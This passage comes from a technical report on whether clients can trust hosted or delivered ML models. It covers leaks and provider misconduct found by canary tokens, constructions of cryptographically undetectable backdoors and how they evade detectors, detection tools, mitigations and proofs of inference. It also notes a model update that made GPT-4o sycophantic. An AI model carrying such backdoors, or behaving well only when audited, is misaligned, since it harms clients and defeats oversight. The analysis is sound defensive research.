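Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. Researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell from its name whether their findings still applied.

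Because of routine changes, a bank that approves a hosted loan classifier in March may be using a different one in May, even if its provider is honest. These changes also make cheating harder to prove, because a provider accused of substituting a different model can say that it updated its software. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could also tune a changed system to give the old answers to the questions auditors usually ask.

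### Two million prompts with bait

Tests of a model's answers can't show who has read the prompts. To investigate this, the security company Dragos used canary tokens, which are fake secrets that nobody has an innocent reason to use. From July to November, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud, so if someone opened a link or used a key, the researchers knew which prompt it had come from. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

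Intruders had broken into three companies that host models. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Within hours, they tried some of the stolen keys, used them to search for more credentials, and tried to create their own user accounts. The hosts were also handling requests from real customers, which the attackers almost certainly copied.

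Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag. Constantin quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". An intruder can copy each prompt before the provider deletes it.

Other leaks did not involve a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* describes a marketplace that passes each request to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. A reseller that switches on logging can read and keep the prompts. The resellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who were using the bait passwords to try to log in to the researchers' test servers. This was deliberate misuse, because answering a prompt does not require trying a customer's password.

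Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Some large US providers also came back to open links. Opening a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a login attempt, since security software may open links automatically to look for malware. But a provider that promised not to store a prompt and later opens a link from it has kept at least the link.

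The method detects only people and programs that use the bait. A provider that stored every prompt and trained a model on them might never open a link or try a key. The study can therefore prove that a leak happened, but it can't rule out misuse when the bait goes unused.

### What the companies said afterwards

On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three providers, which it did not name, and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints. Dragos did not name the companies it found breached either, so the removed providers may not be the same companies. OpenRouter said the findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself, and that it was adapting Dragos's method so it could keep testing providers. It was also checking whether any of them forwarded requests to third parties. It published a list of providers' own security notices, but said some affected providers had not issued one.

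MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published a notice on 24 November about its security system, which had stored and opened links from clients' prompts. It said that it had disabled the system's handling of links on the routes where it had confirmed the problem, and had deleted the stored links. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. By MiniMax's account, it broke a promise but did not mean to exploit anyone's data, and nothing public contradicts that.

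Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, was broken into twice, and the case also involved a broken promise. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated criminal group was behind the first break-in. In the second, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud company that hosted them. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list Cursor, Notion and Uber among the companies affected.

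Notion, which makes software for organising work, had sent customers' chats to Fireworks for classification as part of a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first reported on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be only artificial test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have accessed customer data. The final set of accessed data included chat transcripts, and the incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but users may have typed names or passwords into the chats.

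KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion's statement that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used", despite the contract's promise of zero data retention. In its update, Fireworks did not discuss Notion and said its inference service retains nothing by default.

Notion and Fireworks may have understood the promise of zero data retention (ZDR) differently. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that Fireworks' account-wide ZDR setting is off by default and does not erase files that customers uploaded earlier for batch jobs, which process many requests together. If Notion's classification ran as batch jobs, that might explain why Fireworks had stored the chats, but neither company's public statement confirms it. Notion found out about the stored chats only because criminals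 stole them.

Clients seldom discover such problems in ordinary use:

| Case | Kind | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Routers that inserted malicious code into tool calls | Deliberate cheating | Researchers sent test requests |
| Marketplace resellers who tried customers' credentials | Deliberate cheating | Dragos planted bait |
| Shadow APIs that seemed to supply weaker models | Probably substitution; intent unproved | Researchers compared answers with official services |
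| MiniMax storing and opening links | Broken promise | MiniMax investigated after OpenRouter's report |
| Fireworks keeping Notion's chats | Broken promise and break-in | Criminals stole the chats |
| Three hosts that leaked Dragos's prompts | Break-in | Dragos planted bait |
| GPT-4o becoming too agreeable | Innocent change | Users noticed |

Users themselves noticed only one problem in the table, the innocent one. The clearest deliberate cheating came from routers and marketplace resellers, which stand between the client and the company that runs the model. Larger companies appear mainly in cases of break-ins, broken promises and routine changes. They may be more honest, but they are also harder to test, because outsiders have no trusted copies of their private models to compare with.

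### No confirmed planted backdoor

None of these investigations looked for backdoors, and none found a commercial provider that had planted one in a model it sold or hosted. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a service supplied the advertised model, and Dragos tested whether anyone used secrets from its prompts, but a model with a backdoor could pass both tests.

The malicious routers come closest to the provider that security analysis assumes. They secretly changed answers to harm the client, but they did not alter the model. A company that hosts a model can also secretly change its answers, so it needs a backdoor less than a firm like Snoogle, which delivers a classifier and then loses control of it.

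The lack of a confirmed case could mean that providers don't plant backdoors, perhaps because easier ways to cheat exist, or that nobody has found the backdoors they plant. An auditor can look for model substitution by measuring ordinary answers, since it can affect thousands of them, but a backdoor may not affect any until its planter uses it.

### Precedents from outside machine learning

Other industries have had suppliers that sabotaged their own products. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it weaken many of the machines so the two agencies could read customers' messages. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story only in 2020. The customers were governments, many with their own security experts, and they had chosen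 a supplier from a neutral country partly because it seemed trustworthy.

Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST adopted in 2006, is the closest precedent for a mathematical backdoor. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. From a secret number s, the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, then uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret. Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. That person can recover the point sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and then calculate

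e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

This reveals the generator's next secret and every later output. Someone who doesn't know e would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted the design. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted a backdoor. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows e. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q with another point, so an outsider could use a weakness that only the designer should have been able to exploit.

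A provider might behave well only while it is being audited, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Software in about 11 million cars detected official emissions tests, partly from how the driver moved the steering wheel. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving. Volkswagen had a valuable reputation and the scandal cost it more than €30 billion, but the prospect of such a loss doesn't deter a company whose managers expect to pass every test.

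Suspicion can also be wrong. The NSA supplied unexplained "seed" numbers for elliptic curves that became part of a US standard in 2000. Some cryptographers feared that the agency had searched for seeds that produced curves with a secret weakness. People spent years trying to reconstruct a joke phrase that was said to be the source of the seeds. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its AI models had found the real source, an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reports reproducing the result. This makes a backdoor in those curves much less plausible. Both the seeds and Dual EC came from the NSA, so a client who judged them only by their supplier would probably have been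 wrong about one.

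## Whether a client can find or disable a backdoor in a delivered model

Nobody has publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in a commercial model, but this is limited reassurance because cryptographers have proved that people looking for some backdoors would not find them. The proofs apply only to particular kinds of model, though, and a client can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it.

### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

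Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with an honest training procedure, Train, which takes examples and returns a classifier h. Suppose h answers +1 to approve a loan and −1 to refuse it. A dishonest trainer uses two other procedures:

- Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret, the backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

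Let A be any efficient test that looks at a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. This means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n, roughly the length of the key, grows. In the black-box version, A can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, it can also read every weight.

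The bank's accuracy check is one such test. If h̃ missed the accuracy target noticeably more often than h, the bank could use the check to tell them apart, and the backdoor would be detectable. The same reasoning applies to fairness audits, robustness tests, and any other efficient test the bank thinks of after delivery. Even if Train always produced classifiers that were robust to small input changes, a dishonest trainer could deliver one that a small change to any input would fool, and the bank could not tell the difference.

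A bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise may not know what Train should be, so it has less information than the tester in the definition.

### A signature hidden in a loan application

The first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones.

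Snoogle trains an honest classifier h and adds a signature checker beside it. The combined model treats each application as having three parts: the main content w, one bit y that states the decision Snoogle wants, and some low-order digits σ. It then follows a simple rule:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), give the decision that y requests.
- Otherwise, give the answer h(w, y, σ).

To "clean" a customer's profile, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the low-order digits. Every application without a valid signature gets the same answer the honest classifier would give, so the bank could find a difference only by forging a signature. At a common security level, each random guess has at most about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of succeeding. A bank that tested a million applications a second for a century would have less than one chance in 10²² of finding a difference.

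The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is a very mild assumption, since most of modern cryptography relies on it.

The input needs enough room for a signature, and a common type takes up 512 bits. A short form with a name, age, income, address and amount is therefore a poor place for this backdoor. The last two digits of a loan amount, for example, have only 100 possible values, and the bank could try them all. A scanned payslip with a million pixels has enough room, because changing the last bit of a few hundred pixels makes no visible difference. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, adapted the construction to images in this way. Their system reads a message and signature from fixed pixel positions and, if the signature is valid, swaps the scores so that the model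 outputs a wrong label.

This backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature checker, although Goldwasser and colleagues show that some checkers fit into four layers of an ordinary-looking network. Even someone who finds the checker can't use the backdoor without the signing key.

The construction is also non-replicable, meaning that examples of doctored inputs don't help anyone make new ones. Formally, an attacker who can request as many doctored inputs as it likes has almost the same chance of making a new one as an attacker who has seen none. A simpler design would not have this property. Suppose Snoogle divided the fields of an application into groups and had the model check a secret checksum for each group. A random application would almost never pass, but a customer who knew the groups could copy the checksums from one cleaned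 profile and start a rival service. Signatures prevent this because each one is valid only for its own message.

Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business but does not help it hide from an investigation. A bank that obtained the original and cleaned profiles of one Snoogle customer could submit both and see the decision change. If it then found the verification key in the weights, it could check every application in its records and identify all of Snoogle's customers.

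### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction hides from a client who reads every weight. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i has a vector gᵢ and a shift bᵢ, both chosen at random and never trained. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

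An honest trainer draws the entries of each gᵢ from a bell curve. Snoogle first chooses a secret key k, which is itself a list of numbers, and then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds the key to the input. If gᵢ·k = 2.5, the angle inside the cosine grows by 2π × 2.5 = 5π, and

cos(θ + 5π) = −cos θ.

Every half-integer has this effect, so every term in the sum changes sign and the decision flips. The proof assumes that no score lies extremely close to zero, where a small rounding error could change the decision.

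The tampered vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only along the direction of the key, and from other directions the vectors look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test for the layers could be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption methods on that belief.

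Snoogle does the rest of the training honestly, and the backdoor stays hidden even if Snoogle shows the bank the random numbers it used. A similar construction works for one-layer networks with the more common ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative, but it relies on a different assumption.

These backdoors are easy to copy. Anyone who has an application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it on every other application. The proof also assumes that the trainer does not change the random layer. In most networks, all the weights start out random and are then trained, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive this.

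In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with two standard Python numerical libraries. They had to derive some steps that the original proof left out, including an exact formula for drawing the layered vectors. They ran a few standard statistical tests on the weights and the model's answers and found no evidence of a difference from clean models. Their work suggests that a trainer needs no special cryptographic software to plant such a backdoor. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could detect one, because an efficient test they didn't run might still detect it, and they did not try to reproduce the lattice argument.

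Hiding a backdoor is also of little use if attackers can do as well without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) say in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the cosine backdoor has this weakness. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that someone who has the model but not the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their key changes an input far less than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, but they did not analyse what a determined attacker could find. Snoogle could therefore train the classifier honestly, keep a copy of the weights and use it to search for changes that get a loan approved, so the bank would face much the same danger without a backdoor.

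### Backdoors in deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to give the trainer a power that nobody else has. Their construction covers networks with many layers, subject to three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random bell-curve numbers and stays fixed during training. It compresses n inputs into m numbers, with m much smaller than n.
- The later layers may neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, so inputs that are far apart after the first layer stay reasonably far apart.
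- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer picks a secret pattern z in which every entry is +1 or −1. It then draws the matrix A so that Az is almost zero. Since

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, and gives almost the same output.

Changing every position of the input in this way hardly changes the output, whereas in the usual adversarial example a tiny change to the input causes a large change in the output. Snoogle could take an application that the classifier approves and shift every figure according to the pattern, and the score would barely change even if the new figures described a much riskier borrower. The pattern would not let Snoogle turn a refusal of its choice into an approval.

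The hiding does not depend on limits to the client's computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference that any test whatsoever can achieve between its chances of flagging a backdoored model and an honest one. Apart from a slowly growing factor, this distance is of the order of √(m/n). They measure the backdoor's strength by comparing the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve with the largest one that the holder of z gets. The strength is at least of the order of

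2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. A backdoor gives its holder an advantage only if its strength is greater than 1. This part of the result does need an assumption, again about the hardness of lattice problems.

If we ignore constants and slowly growing factors, the distance is about 0.1 for n = 10,000 and m = 100. If Snoogle were equally likely to have delivered either kind of model, the best possible test would correctly identify which kind it was about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the same n and m, the strength is about 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or 10²⁷, divided by β. Depth can greatly reduce the strength. With ten layers of a common type that shrinks negative numbers a hundredfold, β could be as large as 10²⁰, which would leave a strength of about 10⁷.

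There is a small chance of detection because the backdoor slightly lowers the sum of the squared weights in the first layer. In an honest layer with a million weights, that sum is about 1,000,000, with a typical random variation of about 1,400. In a backdoored layer, it is about 100 lower on average. A client can learn almost nothing from the sum for one model, but a regulator that could examine several thousand models from the same supplier might see the pattern.

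Computer arithmetic sets another limit. A strength of 10²⁷ requires Az to cancel to within about 10⁻²⁸, but neural networks usually store weights with seven significant digits or fewer, so rounding would destroy most of an advantage that large.

The experiments have not yet shown a backdoor that is both strong and statistically hidden. In one test with n = 100 and m = 30, the planted pattern gave a result of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other search methods got no lower than 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that planting a backdoor this strong takes the model outside their statistical guarantee. They think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it, but leave the question open. They also trained a network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. There √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a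 client's tests to fail.

### Pretrained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend white-box hiding to the kinds of image models that people download. Pretrained models are a problem for the proof because nobody knows the probability distribution of honestly trained weights, so there is no obvious Train to compare with.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, avoid this problem by adding random noise to some of a clean model's weights and using the result as the honest reference. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise almost never changes the model's answers. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a faint signal along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The trigger, a slight change across the image, activates this signal, and the later layers pass it on to the score of the attacker's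 chosen class.

Telling the two noisy models apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along one hidden direction with few nonzero entries. Researchers have good reasons to think sparse PCA is hard. But the guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

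*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the noisy reference model would not occur naturally. A detector that rejected every model with added noise would also reject the reference, which the proof counts as a false alarm. In practice, an honest supplier has no reason to add the noise, so a client could reject such models with little risk of rejecting an honest supplier's model. If the original model is public, the client could detect the change by comparing the files.

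Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three sets of images. In ResNet-18, a standard network, the backdoor reduced accuracy on everyday objects from 86.8% to 78.3%, while noise alone left it at 86.8%. A client who knew what accuracy to expect could have noticed the drop, whatever the theorem implies for very large networks. The newer Vision Transformer lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on every set. The trigger in that network worked on 99.6% of images of everyday objects, but on only 70.8% of traffic signs.

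Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor from directions that the network has already learned. A network that distinguishes two types of blood cell must represent the difference, and their method strengthens the corresponding direction in a single layer. They then compute a trigger that pushes an image along that direction. In one ResNet-18 model, the trigger caused one type of blood cell to be classified as another 96% of the time, with no loss of overall accuracy. The same trigger worked 19% of the time on the clean model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the change.

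For some pairs of classes, the backdoor barely raised the trigger's success rate. In one Vision Transformer trained on tissue images, the trigger worked 96% of the time on the clean model and 100% of the time on the backdoored one, so an outsider with a copy of the clean model could have done nearly as well without the backdoor.

| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot find it | What the hiding relies on |
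|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Anyone limited to queries | One-way functions |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer, with fixed random weights | Any efficient reader of the weights | Lattice problems |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Many layers, with a fixed random first layer | Any reader, apart from a small advantage | No computational assumption |
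| Sparse signal in noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pretrained image classifiers | Any efficient reader comparing it with a noisy clean model | Sparse PCA |
| Learned directions (Eggen and colleagues) | Image classifiers | Unproved | A conjecture |

None of the constructions in the table gives a practical, white-box undetectable backdoor for a large language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers some language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. Even the honest models in that work have to contain scrambled circuits, so a client would have no reason to mistake an ordinary language model for one of them.

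### How well detectors find ordinary backdoors

Most known backdoors come from training on poisoned examples, as in the *BadNets* experiments, and nobody has proved that such backdoors are hard to find. Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a widely used one, searches for the smallest change to images that would make the model assign them to each class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the detector flags the model.

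This method works best when the trigger is a small patch. It can miss triggers that spread across the whole image, like those in the 2026 papers. Choudhary and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on their models. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate averaged 0.12, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor in all 16 set-ups that Eggen and colleagues tested. One would expect these results from backdoors designed to avoid leaving the usual traces, and they are little evidence of how well the detectors work against careless attackers.

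Language models need different methods, because they have no short list of classes to check and a trigger could be any phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on these models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that produce unusual patterns in the model's attention and outputs. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour.

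The 2025 *ConfGuard* paper instead proposes monitoring the model's answers while it is in use. A model that has learned to produce a fixed response to a trigger tends to assign unusually high probability to every word of that response. In most of the paper's tests, this signal exposed nearly all triggered answers and caused few false alarms. The method can stop an attack only as it happens, and the client needs access to the model's word probabilities.

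Current detectors can therefore do well against ordinary backdoors in language models, at least when the planted behaviour is a recognisable response. Both methods look for side effects of training on poisoned examples. A provider that writes weights by hand may not produce them, and one that knows which scanner the client uses can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

### Does the client have to assume the risk?

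Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. They prove that some backdoors escape every efficient test, so no such test can reduce the risk to zero. Their proofs don't show that the risk is large, because they leave open how many real backdoors are of this kind and whether any real model contains one.

How much a clean scan lowers the risk of a backdoor depends on which kind a dishonest Snoogle would plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance Snoogle planted a backdoor, and that the bank's scanner catches 90% of ordinary backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It also flags 5% of models with undetectable backdoors, since it can't tell them from clean ones. If a dishonest Snoogle would always use an ordinary backdoor, a clean scan reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.1%.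 If it would be equally likely to use either kind, the risk falls to about 0.6%. If it would always use an undetectable one, the risk stays at 1%.

A scan for backdoors is less useful the more skilled the trainer is and the more the trainer knows about the scan. It is most useful against a careless insider or an outsider who slipped poisoned examples into the training data, and least useful against a capable company that expects the scan.

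A client's chance of finding a backdoor also depends on the type of model. A bank that receives a decision tree with twenty branches can read all of it. The proofs for random features and for a compressing first layer require a layer of random weights that training does not change, and the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues requires scrambled circuits even in honest models. The bank can specify a network with neither. Snoogle could still plant a backdoor, but those proofs would no longer guarantee that it stays hidden.

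Hidden-trigger methods also have legitimate uses, so finding a signature checker in a model does not prove that its maker meant harm. Ngo and colleagues use the same mechanism to let owners prove that a stolen model is theirs, to restrict a model to authorised users, and to trace which customer leaked a copy. A supplier could tell clients about such a feature in advance. If the supplier kept it secret, it would be hard to show afterwards that the feature was harmless.

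### Adding noise to the input

A client that can't find a trigger may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original input x and the altered input x′ produce almost the same set of noisy copies, so the averaged answers are almost the same too. The defence needs only a few runs per input, and it works however the trainer built the model.

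For the loan classifier, the bank might add or subtract a random amount of up to $500 before each run. This would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits of the requested amount. But the averaged answers are accurate only if applicants with similar figures deserve similar scores. A rule that refuses everyone who earns less than $30,000 breaks this condition near the threshold. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate.

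The bank also has to know roughly how large the trigger is. If Snoogle knows how much noise to expect, it can use a larger change or add an error-correcting code to keep the signature readable despite some damage. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer might hide a backdoor that can be disabled only by enough noise to ruin the model's predictions. The bank should therefore choose the amount of noise after delivery and keep it secret. It can also limit the size of the trigger by refusing inputs that look odd.

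### Retraining and copying the model

Further training can leave a backdoor completely intact. Training adjusts each weight according to how changing it would affect the model's errors. The signature checker does not affect the model's output unless the input has a valid signature, so in natural designs its weights have no effect on the errors and training does not change them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that a network whose units output only 0 or 1 can be built so that standard training can't change it, whatever data the client uses. They place three copies of the network side by side and take a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so every derivative is zero. This construction is easy to notice, because a client who retrained the model would see that no weight had moved and know that something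 was wrong.

In experiments on real image models, retraining weakened the backdoor in some models but not others. Choudhary and colleagues retrained their backdoored models on 1% of the original training data. For a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs, the trigger's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. For two other networks trained on everyday objects, it stayed at 99% or more. The client doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure whether retraining weakened the backdoor.

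Eggen and colleagues also removed little-used weights, limited the largest ones and added noise to the weights, stopping before accuracy fell by more than five points. They conclude that no defence disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable, but this seems not to hold in every case. In one tissue classifier, limiting the largest weights cut the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%. The same trigger succeeded 27% of the time on the clean model, so the defence had removed most of the backdoor's effect. In other cases the same defence did almost nothing.

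A more thorough option is distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Ngo and colleagues mention it as a weakness of their watermark, since a thief could use it to copy a model without the signature checker. A client could also use it to remove a backdoor. The bank would send ordinary applications to Snoogle's classifier, record the decisions and train its own classifier to reproduce them. None of those applications would carry a valid signature, so every decision would come from the honest part of the model and the copy would learn nothing about the backdoor.

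This argument is strong for signature backdoors but less certain for backdoors that exploit directions the network has learned, because a copy trained on the same decisions may learn similar directions. Snoogle could also have biased the ordinary decisions, and the copy would inherit that bias. The bank would need enough computing power and expertise to train a model, and it may have hired Snoogle because it lacked them, although imitating a finished classifier is often easier than designing one.

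### Correcting answers without trusting the model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, look for ways to remove a backdoor's effect without learning whether the model has one. They build on random self-reduction, an older technique for recovering the answer for one input from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs.

Suppose the right answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with all arithmetic modulo a prime. A model M gives the right answer on 99% of possible inputs, but its trainer may have chosen where the other 1% lie. To get the answer for x, the client draws a random input r and calculates

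M(x + r) − M(r).

Because f is a weighted sum, f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Taken separately, x + r and r are completely random, so each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time for every x, including one the trainer doctored. The client can repeat the calculation with new values of r and take the most common result.

As in Freivalds' check, the client chooses its random numbers after the provider has committed to a model, so the provider can't prepare for them. The model never receives x by itself. The client doesn't need access to the weights or an estimate of the trigger's size, and both are advantages over adding noise.

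The defence relies on structure in the correct answers, which the trainer does not control. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend it to problems where the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers. For another class of functions, they show how to build a new model free of the old one's backdoors. A simple credit score might be close enough to linear, but face recognition and conversation probably lack this kind of structure. A client with a nearly linear problem could often train its own model anyway.

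Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a client can correct bad answers even when it cannot detect bad inputs. They study inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. For classification, they prove that the two kinds of defence are equivalent. One direction holds because a client that can reliably correct the classifier's answers can compare each corrected answer with the original and treat any difference as a warning.

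That comparison fails for models that generate text or images, because one request can have many good answers. Two different summaries of a report may both be correct, so a difference between them is not a sign of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct generative tasks for which, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can detect the malicious inputs, but a defender can correct the answers with far fewer resources than the original training needed. They designed these tasks for the proof, so the result does not give clients a defence for a commercial language model. It does show that even if an attack on a generative model is proven undetectable, a client may still be able to make it harmless.

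## What it costs to prove that the provider did the work, and what the proof leaves open

A client who can't find a backdoor in a finished model might instead ask the provider to prove how it trained or ran the model. Freivalds' check does something similar for a single matrix product, but a neural network also has steps that are not matrix products, and the client often can't see the weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) called cryptographic proofs infeasible for large models. By November, researchers had produced such proofs for models with 32 billion and 400 billion weights, each on a single graphics processor.

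### How a proof of inference works

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then runs the model and rewrites the whole computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime p. Finally, it proves that the equations hold for the committed weights, the client's prompt and the answer it returned.

Most of the equations come from matrix products. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W to get Y, and each row of X has 4,096 numbers. As in Freivalds' check, random vectors u and v reduce the claim that Y = XW to a claim about one number:

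uᵀYv = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆b₄₀₉₆

Here aₖ is the k-th entry of uᵀX, and bₖ is the k-th entry of Wv. The client has neither X nor W, so it can't add up the terms itself. A method called sumcheck lets it test the total anyway. The provider sends the polynomial

q(t) = Σₖ [(1 − t)aₖ + t aₖ₊₂₀₄₈] [(1 − t)bₖ + t bₖ₊₂₀₄₈]

with k running from 1 to 2,048. The first half of the original sum equals q(0) and the second half equals q(1), so the client checks that they add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number r, and q(r) becomes the claimed total of a new sum with only 2,048 terms. If the original total was false, any polynomial that passes the check must be false too. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the new claim will almost certainly be false as well.

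After 12 rounds, one term is left, which depends on one value calculated from W and one from X. The provider uses the commitment to prove the value from W, and the value from X becomes a claim about the previous layer. The process repeats for each earlier layer until the claim is about the prompt, which the client knows.

Some steps are awkward to write as multiplications and additions, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. For these, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table. Designers usually use the Fiat-Shamir transform to replace the exchange of messages, so the proofs also rely on the assumption that the transform's hash function behaves ideally.

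Generating the proof takes far longer than the inference because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups for one 16,384-token sequence in a model with 32 billion weights.

### Proving times for language models

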